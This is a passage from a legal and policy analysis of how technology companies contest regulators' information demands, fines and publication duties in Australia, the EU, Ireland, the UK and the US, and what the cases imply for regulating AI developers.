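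X Corp argued that the notice bound only Twitter Inc., and that the duty to answer it ended when that company ceased to exist. Justice Wheelahan rejected this argument in October 2024. He considered evidence about the law of Nevada, where X Corp is incorporated, under which the company that survives a merger takes on the liabilities of the one it absorbs. He held that X Corp had to answer the notice in Twitter's place. The Full Court of the Federal Court dismissed X Corp's appeal on 31 July 2025.

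If X Corp had won, a foreign company could have avoided answering a regulator's questions by reorganising before the deadline. AI developers also reorganise, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The Australian rulings make it hard for a merged company to refuse to answer questions sent to its predecessor. They may help less if a developer sells its models to a new company and remains only as a shell, because the seller still exists and the buyer may not have taken on its duties. Lawmakers could close this gap by placing the duty to answer on whoever controls the model.

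In 2026, the Federal Court ordered X Corp to pay A$650,000, only A$39,500 (about 6%) more than the infringement notice the company had refused to pay. At 5% a year, the original A$610,500 could have earned about A$61,000 in two years, which is more than the increase. X Corp's legal costs were probably much higher than either the increase or the interest, so it is unlikely to have sued to save money. But a penalty of this size gives a large company little reason to answer on time.

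The fine also doesn't give the regulator the missing information. By 2026 the platform had changed its name, its rules and many of its staff, so even complete answers to the February 2023 questions would have been out of date. Daily penalties for a missing answer, which the EU's Digital Services Act allows, therefore seem better suited to information demands than a single modest fine at the end of a case.

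### Meta's search terms

The leading EU ruling comes from competition law. While investigating how Facebook used data, the European Commission ordered Meta in May 2020 to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms, and threatened it with a penalty of €8 million a day if it didn't. Meta objected that phrases such as "big question" and "shut down" would turn up large numbers of irrelevant documents, some containing employees' medical details or private information about their families.

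Meta challenged the order and asked the General Court to suspend it in the meantime. In October 2020 the court's president agreed in part, allowing Meta to withhold documents that contained sensitive personal data and were unrelated to its business, but only until the Commission set up a safer way to examine them.

The Commission created a procedure for reviewing these documents that December. Meta would put them in a virtual data room, where a few Commission officials could look at them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. Only documents the officials selected as relevant would go into the case file. If the lawyers disagreed with a choice, they could explain why and ask a more senior official to decide.

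The General Court dismissed Meta's case in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20) on 24 May 2023. The Commission may ask for a document if it can reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that the document will help it decide whether the suspected infringement took place. A search can be lawful even if it also finds some irrelevant documents. The court examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically criticised, and declined to judge the list as a whole. It also found that the data room adequately protected private information. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice.

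Meta gained more from its request for interim relief than from its main case. The Commission could still request information, but within eight months of the original order Meta had won better protection for its employees' private documents. A regulator that offers such protection at the start gives companies less to complain about and could avoid several months of delay. AI developers' internal messages and incident reports are also likely to contain personal data, and sometimes security details that would be dangerous if leaked.

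The EU test is narrower than the British one because the Commission's competition powers require a link to a suspected infringement, while Ofcom can ask for information before it suspects anyone. What an AI regulator can demand will therefore depend on the wording of its own power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets the Commission ask developers of general-purpose models for information it needs to assess whether they comply.

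Judges in Britain and the EU treated burden in much the same way. They left it to the company to say which items went too far, and gave little weight to complaints about the demand as a whole. X Corp's merger argument was not about burden. If it had succeeded, X Corp would have been freed from the entire notice, however easy the questions were. None of the three courts cancelled a demand.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

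The Ofcom ruling depended partly on who would see the data. A company that gives information to a regulator in confidence keeps more of its secrets than one that has to publish the information, and it doesn't have to say anything to its customers.

Companies raise further objections when they must publish information. Amazon, for example, complained that its advertising archive would reveal confidential information. In the United States, a company can also argue that being forced to publish a report is compelled speech, and courts have blocked some laws on that basis.

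The distinction between giving information to a regulator and disclosing it to the public isn't always clear. eSafety questions companies privately but publishes reports that summarise the answers and name the companies. A company that receives a notice from eSafety therefore has to assume that the public will see some of what it writes. Whether it can object to publication later depends on what the statute allows the regulator to reveal.

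A regulator can more easily defend a demand for information if it keeps the information confidential, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's work. In March 2026 a judge upheld Ofcom's refusal to disclose details of its meetings with large platforms, accepting Ofcom's interpretation of the Communications Act (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK’s Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech*). Clean Up The Internet, a campaign group, said it intended to appeal. If the same secrecy covered an AI developer's safety tests, outside researchers could not tell whether the regulator had overlooked a problem.

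Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk by separating the duty to report to a regulator from the duty to publish. Suppose a law requires an AI developer to send its full test results to a regulator and to publish a short summary. If a court strikes down the duty to publish, the regulator can still get the results, as long as the law lets one duty stand without the other. If the law requires only publication, the same ruling could leave the regulator with nothing. Confidential reporting is therefore a useful fallback, although it doesn't let the public judge the results for itself.

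## How long does it take before a large fine is final and paid?

Court challenges to large data protection fines against technology companies can last longer than the regulators' own proceedings. WhatsApp's €225 million fine is still not final, eight years after the investigation began. A Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026, 56 months after the regulator imposed it. Unlike the Irish and Luxembourg regulators in these cases, the European Commission can secure payment while a court challenge is pending. X had about three months to pay its €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act or provide a financial guarantee, although the EU's General Court has yet to rule on the case.

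### Four fines from investigation to court

| Fine | Investigation opened | Date of fine | Months with the regulator | Months since the fine | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, €225m | December 2018 | 20 August 2021 | 32 | 63 so far | Court of Justice allowed its case against the European Data Protection Board, 10 February 2026 |
| Amazon, €746m | 2019 | 15 July 2021 | 19 to 30 | 56, until annulment | Regulator said it was preparing a new decision, 27 August 2026 |
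| Meta, €1.2bn | August 2020 | 12 May 2023 | 33 | 43 so far | Irish appeal still pending, 20 April 2026 |
| X, €120m | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 24 | 12 so far | US government applied to support X, 24 September 2026 |

The running totals cover the time from the date of each fine to early December 2026, so they include the weeks or months each company took to file its case. Amazon's case has been back with the regulator for almost nine months, since the annulment.

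The 33 months the regulator took to fine Meta over Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States include a delay caused by litigation. An Irish court order froze the investigation for about eight months, until May 2021, while Meta challenged it.

### Four years on whether WhatsApp could sue

Ireland's Data Protection Commission investigated whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. It sent a draft decision to the other European authorities in December 2020. They disagreed about parts of it, and the European Data Protection Board's binding decision required the Irish regulator to change the fines. These rose from €30 million to €50 million in the draft to €225 million in the final decision.

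WhatsApp therefore had good reason to challenge the Board's decision as well as the Irish regulator's. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case against the Board because it considered the Board's decision an intermediate step. It told WhatsApp to challenge the Irish regulator's final decision in a national court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). It found that the Board had definitively settled every issue that the national authorities referred to it. The Irish regulator could not depart from the result, so the Board's decision directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which must now decide, among other things, whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR.

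The EU courts spent more than four years deciding whether WhatsApp could sue, without examining what it had done. Other companies won't have to repeat that argument, so some of the delay should not recur.

But the ruling could also slow future cases. Under an older principle of EU law, a company that clearly could have challenged an EU decision directly but missed the deadline of about two months generally can't challenge it later in a national court. So a company fined after a dispute at the Board will now probably sue in both the EU and national courts. If the General Court annulled the Board's decision, the Irish fine would lose much of its basis, so an Irish judge may well prefer to wait for the EU courts. The General Court's judgment can itself be appealed.

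### Amazon and the missing finding of negligence

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, opened its investigation of Amazon in 2019 after a complaint lodged in France, according to Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned*. In July 2021 the CNPD found that Amazon had no valid legal basis for using personal data to target advertising. It fined Amazon €746 million and ordered it to change its practices or pay €746,000 a day.

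Amazon appealed on 29 October 2021. The Administrative Tribunal heard the case in January 2024 and rejected the appeal on 18 March 2025 (CNPD, 2025), almost 41 months after Amazon filed it. Amazon appealed again, and the second court ruled in its favour on 12 March 2026, after 12 months.

PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026) reports that the regulator made two mistakes, either of which was enough for the Administrative Court to annul its decision. It had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. It had also treated a fine as the almost automatic result of a breach, without asking whether another measure, such as a reprimand, would be more suitable.

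The requirement to establish fault came from two Court of Justice judgments in December 2023, more than two years after the fine. That court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the date the law took effect, so the Luxembourg court held the regulator to a rule that nobody had spelled out when the fine was imposed. The regulator did have some warning, because the GDPR already listed intent and negligence among the factors to consider when setting a fine.

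The law behind a decision can therefore change during a long appeal. The first fines under AI laws will face the same risk, because courts have interpreted few of the duties. A regulator can protect itself by making a finding on fault and explaining why it chose a fine, even if the statute doesn't clearly require either.

The Administrative Court still agreed with the regulator that Amazon's commercial interests did not justify its use of the data and that Amazon had not informed users adequately. Amazon had obeyed the regulator's order before the appeal hearing in January 2026, so the court no longer had to rule on the daily penalty. For these reasons, the CNPD (2026) presented the outcome as a success. It has a fair case that its findings held up, but users waited years for the change and Amazon has paid nothing.

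The regulator can still impose another fine. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), the regulator's president, Tine Larsen, said on 27 August that it was working with the other EU authorities on a new decision covering fault and proportionality. She said it was too early to give a date or predict the result. Amazon could challenge that decision as well, which might take the dispute into the 2030s if the courts move at the same pace.

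### €4 billion imposed, €20 million collected

By 20 April 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed fines of €4,038,254,500 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its official list, *Fines*. On 21 September it fined Google €403 million over location data (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The next day, the Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026) put total fines at about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid.

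Under Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. A company can appeal to the Circuit Court or the High Court, depending on the size of the fine, and the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal ends. If the company does not appeal, the regulator must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. After confirmation, the regulator issues a payment notice, and the company has 28 days to pay in full. The money goes to the Irish government.

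The background to this arrangement is Ireland's constitution, which largely reserves the administration of justice for the courts. Irish lawmakers commonly require a judge to confirm a regulator's larger fines. The arrangement also protects a company from having to pay a fine that a court later finds unlawful, as a court did with Amazon's fine in Luxembourg. But a refund with interest can give similar protection without leaving the money with the company for years.

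According to the official list, eleven fines on technology companies, totalling €4.02 billion, were still under appeal in April. They made up 99.5% of the total value of the fines the regulator had imposed. It had collected roughly €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single 2022 fine on Meta, the largest any technology company had paid. Most of the other payments came from public bodies, banks and small organisations, though Twitter paid €450,000.

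The courts had not finished with any of the eleven large fines, so the low collection rate doesn't mean that companies have been winning. The oldest of these fines, WhatsApp's, dates from August 2021. Companies still gain from the delay. At 5% a year, €4.02 billion would earn about €200 million annually, around ten times what the regulator has collected in all its listed cases.

The Irish regulator opened its investigation into Google in February 2020 and took more than six and a half years to reach a decision. By 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the fine, Google had also challenged it in court, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

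The automatic delay applies to fines but not to orders to change a company's behaviour, so TikTok had to ask for a separate stay of an order about its data transfers.

### Pay now or find a guarantor

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, according to EU Reporter. The final decision took almost 17 months more, so over two-thirds of the proceedings came after the Commission had told X what it thought was wrong. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it gave researchers too little access to data.

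X and its owner, Elon Musk, went to court in February 2026. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, report that Musk and X.AI Holdings each brought an action, and that two companies behind the platform jointly brought a third. X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the part addressed to it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026).

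These are the first challenges to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The US government has asked to intervene in support of X. If the General Court takes as long with X's challenges as it did with the Zalando and Amazon designations, it will rule around mid-2028, and an appeal could follow.

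The Commission can obtain security for a fine while a court challenge is pending, because suing in the General Court does not suspend the fine. By the due date, usually three months after receiving the decision, the company must either pay provisionally or provide an acceptable guarantee, typically from a bank. A company that does neither owes interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main lending rate.

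A bank guarantee lets the company keep its cash during the case. If it loses, it pays the fine, interest at 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate, and the bank's charge for the guarantee. If the company pays provisionally and then wins, the Commission returns the money with interest.

X met the requirement by March 2026, but it isn't clear whether it paid the fine or provided a guarantee. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as confirming payment, but also says that X complied with one of the two options. Alaphilippe, who runs EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation, writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid to* (2026) that the Commission declined to say which X had chosen. He argues that this refusal weakens the deterrent. He has a point, since other companies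 can't learn much from a payment that the regulator won't confirm. The uncertainty matters less for the EU budget, because either option protects the money if X loses.

The rate of interest on refunds has also caused a dispute. Deutsche Telekom provisionally paid a competition fine, and the General Court later cut it by about €12 million. The Commission repaid the €12 million but refused to pay interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission owed interest at 3.5 points above the central bank's rate, even if it had earned nothing, or lost money, by investing the payment.

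The Commission had wanted to cap the refund rate at 1.55%, the rate Deutsche Telekom would have owed if it had given a guarantee instead of paying and then lost. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *No interest in a U-turn* (2024) points out that the company would also have paid fees for a guarantee. When the EU revised its financial rules, the Commission proposed a refund rate of 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate, to match the interest on guaranteed fines. A lower refund rate reduces what the EU owes when a fine is annulled, but it also gives companies less reason to pay provisionally.

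The same arrangements would apply if the Commission fined a developer of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The arrangements for fines by national regulators depend on national law, so an AI company can face different ones in data protection cases, such as OpenAI's case over a €15 million fine in Italy.

### A hypothetical €100 million fine

Suppose a regulator fines a company €100 million. The company has a 70% chance of losing its appeal, and the courts take four years to decide. If it loses, it then pays the €100 million without interest. Until then, it earns 8% a year on the money.

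At an 8% annual return, the company would need to invest about €73.5 million today to have €100 million in four years. It has a 70% chance of having to pay the fine, so the expected cost today is 0.7 × €73.5 million, or about €51 million. The chance of winning accounts for €30 million of the €49 million difference from the original fine, and the delay accounts for about €19 million.

Now suppose that interest is payable and the central bank's rate is 2%. A company that gives a guarantee then owes 3.5% a year if it loses, or €14 million over four years in simple interest. That raises the expected cost to about €59 million. A bank fee of 1% of the fine each year, which the company pays whether it wins or loses, adds €3 million.

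If the company pays provisionally instead, it gives up €100 million immediately. It has a 30% chance of getting back €114 million in four years, assuming refunds earn 3.5% simple interest a year, and that chance is worth about €25 million today.

| Arrangement | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| Company pays after losing, without interest | €51 million |
| Company gives a guarantee, with interest and a bank fee | €62 million |
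| Company pays at once, with a refund and interest if it wins | €75 million |

On these figures, a company would therefore choose the guarantee over provisional payment. Even at the higher refund rate from the Deutsche Telekom case, 5.5% here, the cost of provisional payment would fall only to about €73 million.

The result depends heavily on the return the company can earn on its cash. At 4% a year, a fine without interest costs about €60 million, and a fine covered by a guarantee costs about €72 million. The second figure is slightly more than the €70 million the company would expect to pay if the courts decided immediately, so a company that provides a guarantee no longer gains from delay. A fast-growing AI developer might value its cash at 15% a year, which reduces the cost of a fine without interest to only €40 million. Interest at a standard rate therefore does least to discourage delay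 by companies that can earn the most on their cash.

Four years is also short compared with the WhatsApp case. If the hypothetical appeal lasted 63 months, the expected cost would fall to about €47 million, using an 8% discount rate and assuming no interest is added to the fine.

These figures leave out legal fees, damage to the company's reputation and the cost of changing its product. For some companies, an order to change the product will matter more than the fine, as it may have for Amazon, whose advertising business depended on the data. Raising the maximum fine would offset some of the benefit of delay, but charging interest at a rate that reflects the company's own returns would reduce that benefit more directly.

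### How often do fines shrink?

The 70% in the calculation is an assumption, because too few cases have been decided to measure the real rate. No court has ruled on X's fine, and the eleven large Irish fines were all still under appeal in April. A success rate from the finished cases would mostly reflect small fines on organisations with little money to spend on appeals.

Some companies have won substantial reductions elsewhere. PPC Land reports that France's highest administrative court cut a €32 million fine on Amazon's French logistics business to €15 million in December 2025. The court accepted some of the systems Amazon used to monitor warehouse workers but upheld the finding that Amazon had kept data for too long.

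Even a complete count of reductions and annulments could mislead. Counting both Amazon rulings as wins for the company would hide that the French ruling settled an amount, whereas the Luxembourg annulment sent the decision back to a regulator that may impose another fine. An average weighted by value would also depend mostly on a few cases, since Meta's €1.2 billion fine alone accounts for 30% of the Irish total in April.

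If a fine is reduced because the company is found to have done nothing wrong, that finding also narrows the duty itself. A finding that the regulator missed a step, as in the EU fee cases, leaves the duty intact.

### Deadlines for investigators but not for judges

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases, and it applies from April 2027. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, though the lead authority can extend the most complex ones by up to 12 months. Cases in which the authorities largely agree can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. The regulation also lets authorities close some complaints early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object. It gives companies and complainants common rights to be heard, which should leave fewer procedural differences for companies to contest.

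The effect on large cases will depend on how often authorities use the extension. The Irish regulator took 24 months to produce its draft decision on WhatsApp. That would miss the standard deadline by nine months but fit within the extended limit of 27 months. The Google investigation, at more than six and a half years, would far exceed both.

Shorter investigations could also produce weaker decisions. The Luxembourg regulator lost its fine because its analysis was incomplete, and a regulator in a hurry may be more likely to make that mistake. But nothing in the WhatsApp or Amazon cases suggests that longer investigations protected the decisions from years of litigation.

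The regulation sets no deadlines for national or EU courts. It leaves Ireland's rule on court confirmation in place, and it does not cover investigations under the DSA or the AI Act. If the Irish regulator had decided the WhatsApp case in 15 months instead of 32, it would have saved 17 months, but the dispute over the fine has already lasted 63 months.

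## Does a rule apply while the case is pending?

A rule or order usually still applies while the case is pending, because filing a lawsuit rarely suspends it. But an appeal is enough to delay, for example, payment of an Irish data protection fine or the extra duties that come with Ofcom's categories. Otherwise, a company that wants to wait for judgment before complying needs interim relief, a temporary court order suspending the measure. Amazon gained about seven months this way before it had to publish its advertising archive. The EU courts refused Pornhub and XVideos the same relief. In Ireland, TikTok delayed an order to stop transferring data to China until the High Court had decided its appeal.

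### What a company has to show

| Courts | Strength of the case | Harm before judgment | What the judge weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At least one argument needs full examination | Serious and irreparable | The company's interest against applying the measure at once |
| United States (federal) | Likely to succeed | Likely and irreparable | The hardship to each side, and the public interest |
| Ireland, for regulators' orders that affect the public | Strong, meaning likely to succeed | Well beyond the cost of complying | Harm to the company against harm to the public and to users |
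| UK | A serious issue to be tried | Harm that damages would not repair | The "balance of convenience", including the public interest |

EU judges suspend a decision only in exceptional cases, because EU law presumes that the institutions' decisions are valid. A company can still meet the first condition fairly easily, by raising one difficult legal question that the judge can't settle quickly. Proving irreparable harm is harder, because judges normally expect a company that loses money to sue for damages later, unless the loss threatens its survival, would seriously and permanently reduce its market share, or is impossible to measure. A company that meets both conditions can still lose when the judge weighs its interests against the others at stake.

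American courts require challengers to show more at the start of a case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a challenger seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The last two factors largely merge when the government is the opposing party. In free speech cases, the likelihood of success often decides the result, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. Judges have blocked several child safety laws on this basis, but one denied the AI developer xAI a preliminary injunction in an early challenge to an AI law.

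Under the balance of convenience test, UK courts consider which side would suffer more if the temporary decision turned out to be wrong. In a commercial dispute, the availability of damages often decides the question. Damages matter less in a case against a regulator, because an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle a company to them, so the public interest in enforcing the law carries more weight. A company usually needs a particularly strong case to stop a public authority from enforcing legislation.

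### Amazon's seven months

On 6 July 2023, Amazon asked the General Court of the European Union to suspend two of the duties that followed from its designation under the DSA. These were to offer shoppers recommendations that do not rely on profiling and to publish an archive of its advertisements. Both duties were due to start in late August, four months after the Commission notified Amazon of its designation. The court provisionally suspended the designation on 28 July, and its president ruled on the request two months later in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023).

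The president refused to suspend the duty on recommendations. Amazon had argued that shoppers who opted out would see less relevant products, blame Amazon and leave. He thought Amazon could avoid this by explaining the choice to them. Amazon had also argued that its loss could not be quantified, but had estimated it at between $500 million and $3.8 billion. The estimate counted against Amazon, because a company can claim damages for a loss it can estimate.

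The court's president suspended publication of the archive, though Amazon still had to compile it. The archive would show how long each advertising campaign ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. He reasoned that competitors could not forget this information once they had read it, so a later victory would do little to help Amazon.

The Commission appealed, and in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) the Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the European Union set the suspension aside on 27 March 2024. The General Court's president had let Amazon make a long written submission on confidentiality without giving the Commission a chance to answer it. That error was enough to overturn the order, but the Vice-President then decided Amazon's request himself.

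He agreed with the president on the first two conditions. Whether the archive breached Amazon's rights was a serious legal question without a clear precedent. The harm was probably irreparable, because nobody could work out who had read the archive and how much each reader had cost Amazon.

The balance of interests changed the result. The Vice-President pointed out that winning the main case would still be useful to Amazon. The archive had to be updated continuously, so after a win Amazon could stop publishing and run new campaigns that competitors could not see. Advertising made up only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and Amazon had not shown that publication would endanger its existence or long-term development. A suspension could delay the law's aims for several years and would give Amazon lighter duties than other designated platforms.

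Amazon had some reason to complain, since the court accepted that it would probably suffer irreparable harm and the Commission had not argued that a delay would permanently defeat the law's purpose. But the Vice-President gave more weight to the lawmakers' view that advertising on very large platforms was risky enough to need public scrutiny, and he did not think an interim judge should second-guess that view.

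He also refused Amazon's request for another 28 days to comply. Counting from late August 2023, Amazon had delayed the archive by about seven months and the recommendations requirement by about one. If the Commission had not appealed and the suspension had lasted until the General Court dismissed Amazon's main case in November 2025, the public would have waited about 27 months, almost 20 months longer, for an archive that the court found lawful.

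### Pornhub and XVideos

On 1 March 2024, before the Amazon appeal was decided, the owners of Pornhub and XVideos asked the General Court to suspend the same duty. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, was willing to compile the archive and show it to regulators and approved researchers, but not to the public. The court's president asked both companies what the Amazon ruling meant for their cases, then refused Aylo's request on 2 July and the XVideos owner's on 12 July. Like Amazon, both companies met the first two conditions but lost on the balance of interests.

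Aylo and XVideos might have expected to do better than Amazon, because they depended far more on advertising. Aylo told the General Court of the European Union that advertising brought in 99% of Pornhub's revenue (*Aylo Freesites v Commission*, 2024). XVideos said that advertising was its only income and that the site might no longer exist by the time of a judgment (*WebGroup Czech Republic v Commission*, 2024). But neither supplied financial figures for its wider group, so the court's president could not tell whether the business was in danger.

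A company will therefore find it hard to rely on financial loss. If it estimates the loss, as Amazon did for recommendations, the court may tell it to claim damages. If it gives no figures, the court may not believe that the loss threatens its survival. To succeed, it would need to provide full accounts showing that it might not survive until judgment, which a large technology group will rarely be able to do.

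Aylo also warned that people could use the archive for "doxing", or exposing someone's identity to harass them. It estimated that 20% of Pornhub's advertisers were individuals, including performers promoting their own channels. This was a more sympathetic argument than lost revenue, but Aylo raised it late and had not included the performers' privacy in its main case. Nor had it shown that the names in the archive would be enough to identify the performers.

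The Court of Justice dismissed Pornhub's appeal in September 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Court of Justice dismissed Aylo appeal in lawsuit challenging designation*) and XVideos' appeal on 25 February 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeal*). In a Stanford working paper, Prescott (2026) thinks other strategies that platforms might use to avoid publishing the archive are also unlikely to work.

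### TikTok's data transfers to China

In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could remotely access European users' data without adequate safeguards. It also ordered TikTok to handle the data in line with the GDPR and to suspend transfers to China. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to pause these orders. A judge granted a temporary stay in June 2025, well before the 29 November deadline reported in The Irish Times article *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025).

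Mr Justice Mulcahy continued the stay on 13 November. TikTok said complying could cost it more than €1 billion, which it would never recover, and force it to relocate thousands of employees. The judge accepted that TikTok would suffer significant damage. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that he considered the damage nearly impossible to quantify and the risk to users limited and temporary.

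The regulator appealed to the Supreme Court, wanting Irish judges to apply an EU test under which a company must raise "serious doubts" about the measure's validity and show urgent and irreversible harm. The court decided that Irish law governed the question, but it made the Irish test much stricter. According to Matheson's *Raising the bar*, a law firm's account of the ruling, a company used to need only an arguable case but now needs a strong one if the order protects large numbers of people. The court also regarded the unrecoverable cost of obeying an order, even one that a judge later quashes, as a normal cost of business in a regulated industry.

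The Supreme Court nevertheless let TikTok keep its stay on 30 April 2026. The High Court had finished hearing the main appeal in March, so the Supreme Court saw little point in deciding whether TikTok's case had been strong enough for a stay. Mr Justice Murray, who gave the lead judgment, thought that a strong enough case would have justified one. He considered the risk to users not significant, and the effect on TikTok without a stay "immense", because it would have disrupted the company's operations as well as costing money.

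The High Court then upheld both the €530 million fine and the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending transfers, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026). On 30 June 2026, The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported that the regulator would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions. By then, more than 57 months after the regulator opened its inquiry, TikTok had still not had to stop the transfers.

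The stay looks reasonable in hindsight. Without it, TikTok might have moved thousands of jobs to obey an order that the court later sent back. But the delay also left users at risk, since staff in China could keep accessing their data after the regulator had correctly found the safeguards inadequate.

TikTok's evidence about its own operations, and the judge's view that the risk to users was small, help to explain why TikTok won interim relief and Amazon did not. The Vice-President in Amazon's case relied on the general importance of the DSA and did not ask how much harm a missing archive would do. The speed of the main case also mattered. The High Court heard TikTok's appeal within a year of the regulator's decision, whereas Amazon waited more than 28 months for a judgment on its designation. A stay does less harm to the public when the court can decide the whole case quickly, so a regulator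 that expects to lose an argument over interim relief could ask for an early trial instead.

### When publication cannot be undone

A duty to publish is difficult for a court to handle while the case is pending, because either enforcing or suspending it can cause a loss that the final judgment won't repair. A company that publishes and later wins can't make the information secret again, but if the court suspends the duty and the company later loses, the public may get the information too late to use it.

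Irreparable harm is easier to prove when a company must publish confidential information than when it would lose sales. If the company's claim of confidentiality is plausible, EU judges generally assume the information is confidential when they assess urgency. They still refused relief in all three archive cases, largely because the companies would keep publishing new information, and a later win could stop further publication.

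That reasoning would be weaker for a document published only once. The Vice-President distinguished Amazon's archive from earlier cases about releasing a particular report or decision, where winning after publication would have gained the company nothing. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Calder Systems, challenges a duty to publish a safety framework and keep it up to date. If it published the framework and won two years later, it could still keep every later version private, much as Amazon could have stopped adding to its archive. If Calder instead had to publish a single report on a security incident, winning after publication would achieve almost nothing, so it would have a better chance of interim relief than it would with the framework.

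A developer might also argue that publication would help criminals attack its systems. Under the EU test, harm to other people can't establish urgency, although the judge can consider it when weighing the interests. Pornhub's failure suggests that the developer would be wise to make the danger part of its main case and identify which details would cause it.

Courts can also suspend only part of a duty. In 2023, the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish its archive but still required the company to compile it. A judge in an AI case could similarly delay publication of a developer's report but still require the developer to finish it and give it to the regulator in confidence.

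## How often have courts blocked or struck down the law itself?

American trial courts have blocked at least part of 14 of the 18 state child safety laws that NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had challenged by June 2026. Appeals courts have acted on seven of those 14 injunctions, throwing out three, suspending one, upholding one and issuing split rulings on two. Laws are harder to challenge elsewhere. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the main Australian challenge, to the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, was not due for a High Court hearing until November 2026.

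### Three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech by companies as well as by people. When a law restricts or compels speech, the judge first decides how strictly to examine it, and that choice often decides the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), a survey by the research arm of the US Congress, courts use three main tests:

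| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech because of its topic or message, or compels a particular message | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech whatever its content, or restricts commercial speech | The law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
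| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |

Small differences between rules can change how strictly a court reviews them. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a California law about addictive feeds. One provision limited children's ability to see how many "likes" a post had. The court found that this restricted speech based on its content, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the provision because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Another provision made children's accounts private by default, whatever they posted, so the court applied the less demanding intermediate scrutiny and let it stand.

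The definition of who must comply can also trigger strict scrutiny. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit, but exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping. A trial judge blocked the law, holding that the exemptions favoured some subjects over others. Florida's law instead applies to platforms with features such as infinite scroll. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, considered that definition neutral.

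The *Zauderer* test matters most for disclosure duties. It comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court said Ohio could require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. A disclosure that doesn't qualify for this test faces intermediate scrutiny if it concerns commercial speech and strict scrutiny if it doesn't. Courts disagree about how to tell whether a disclosure concerns commercial speech. A judge in Colorado looked at the message the state wanted companies to display, whereas the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, looked at the web pages where a Texas message would appear.

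### What *Moody* requires of a challenger

NetChoice has relied heavily on facial challenges, which attack a whole law, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made them harder to win.

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, NetChoice and another trade group challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court agreed that a platform makes protected choices when it decides what to show in a curated feed, but it struck down neither law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on feeds, while the laws might also cover services such as direct messaging. To win a facial challenge on free speech grounds, a company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice's *Litigation Center* lists *Moody* as a victory, which is a fair description of what the Court said about feeds but not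 of what it did with the laws.

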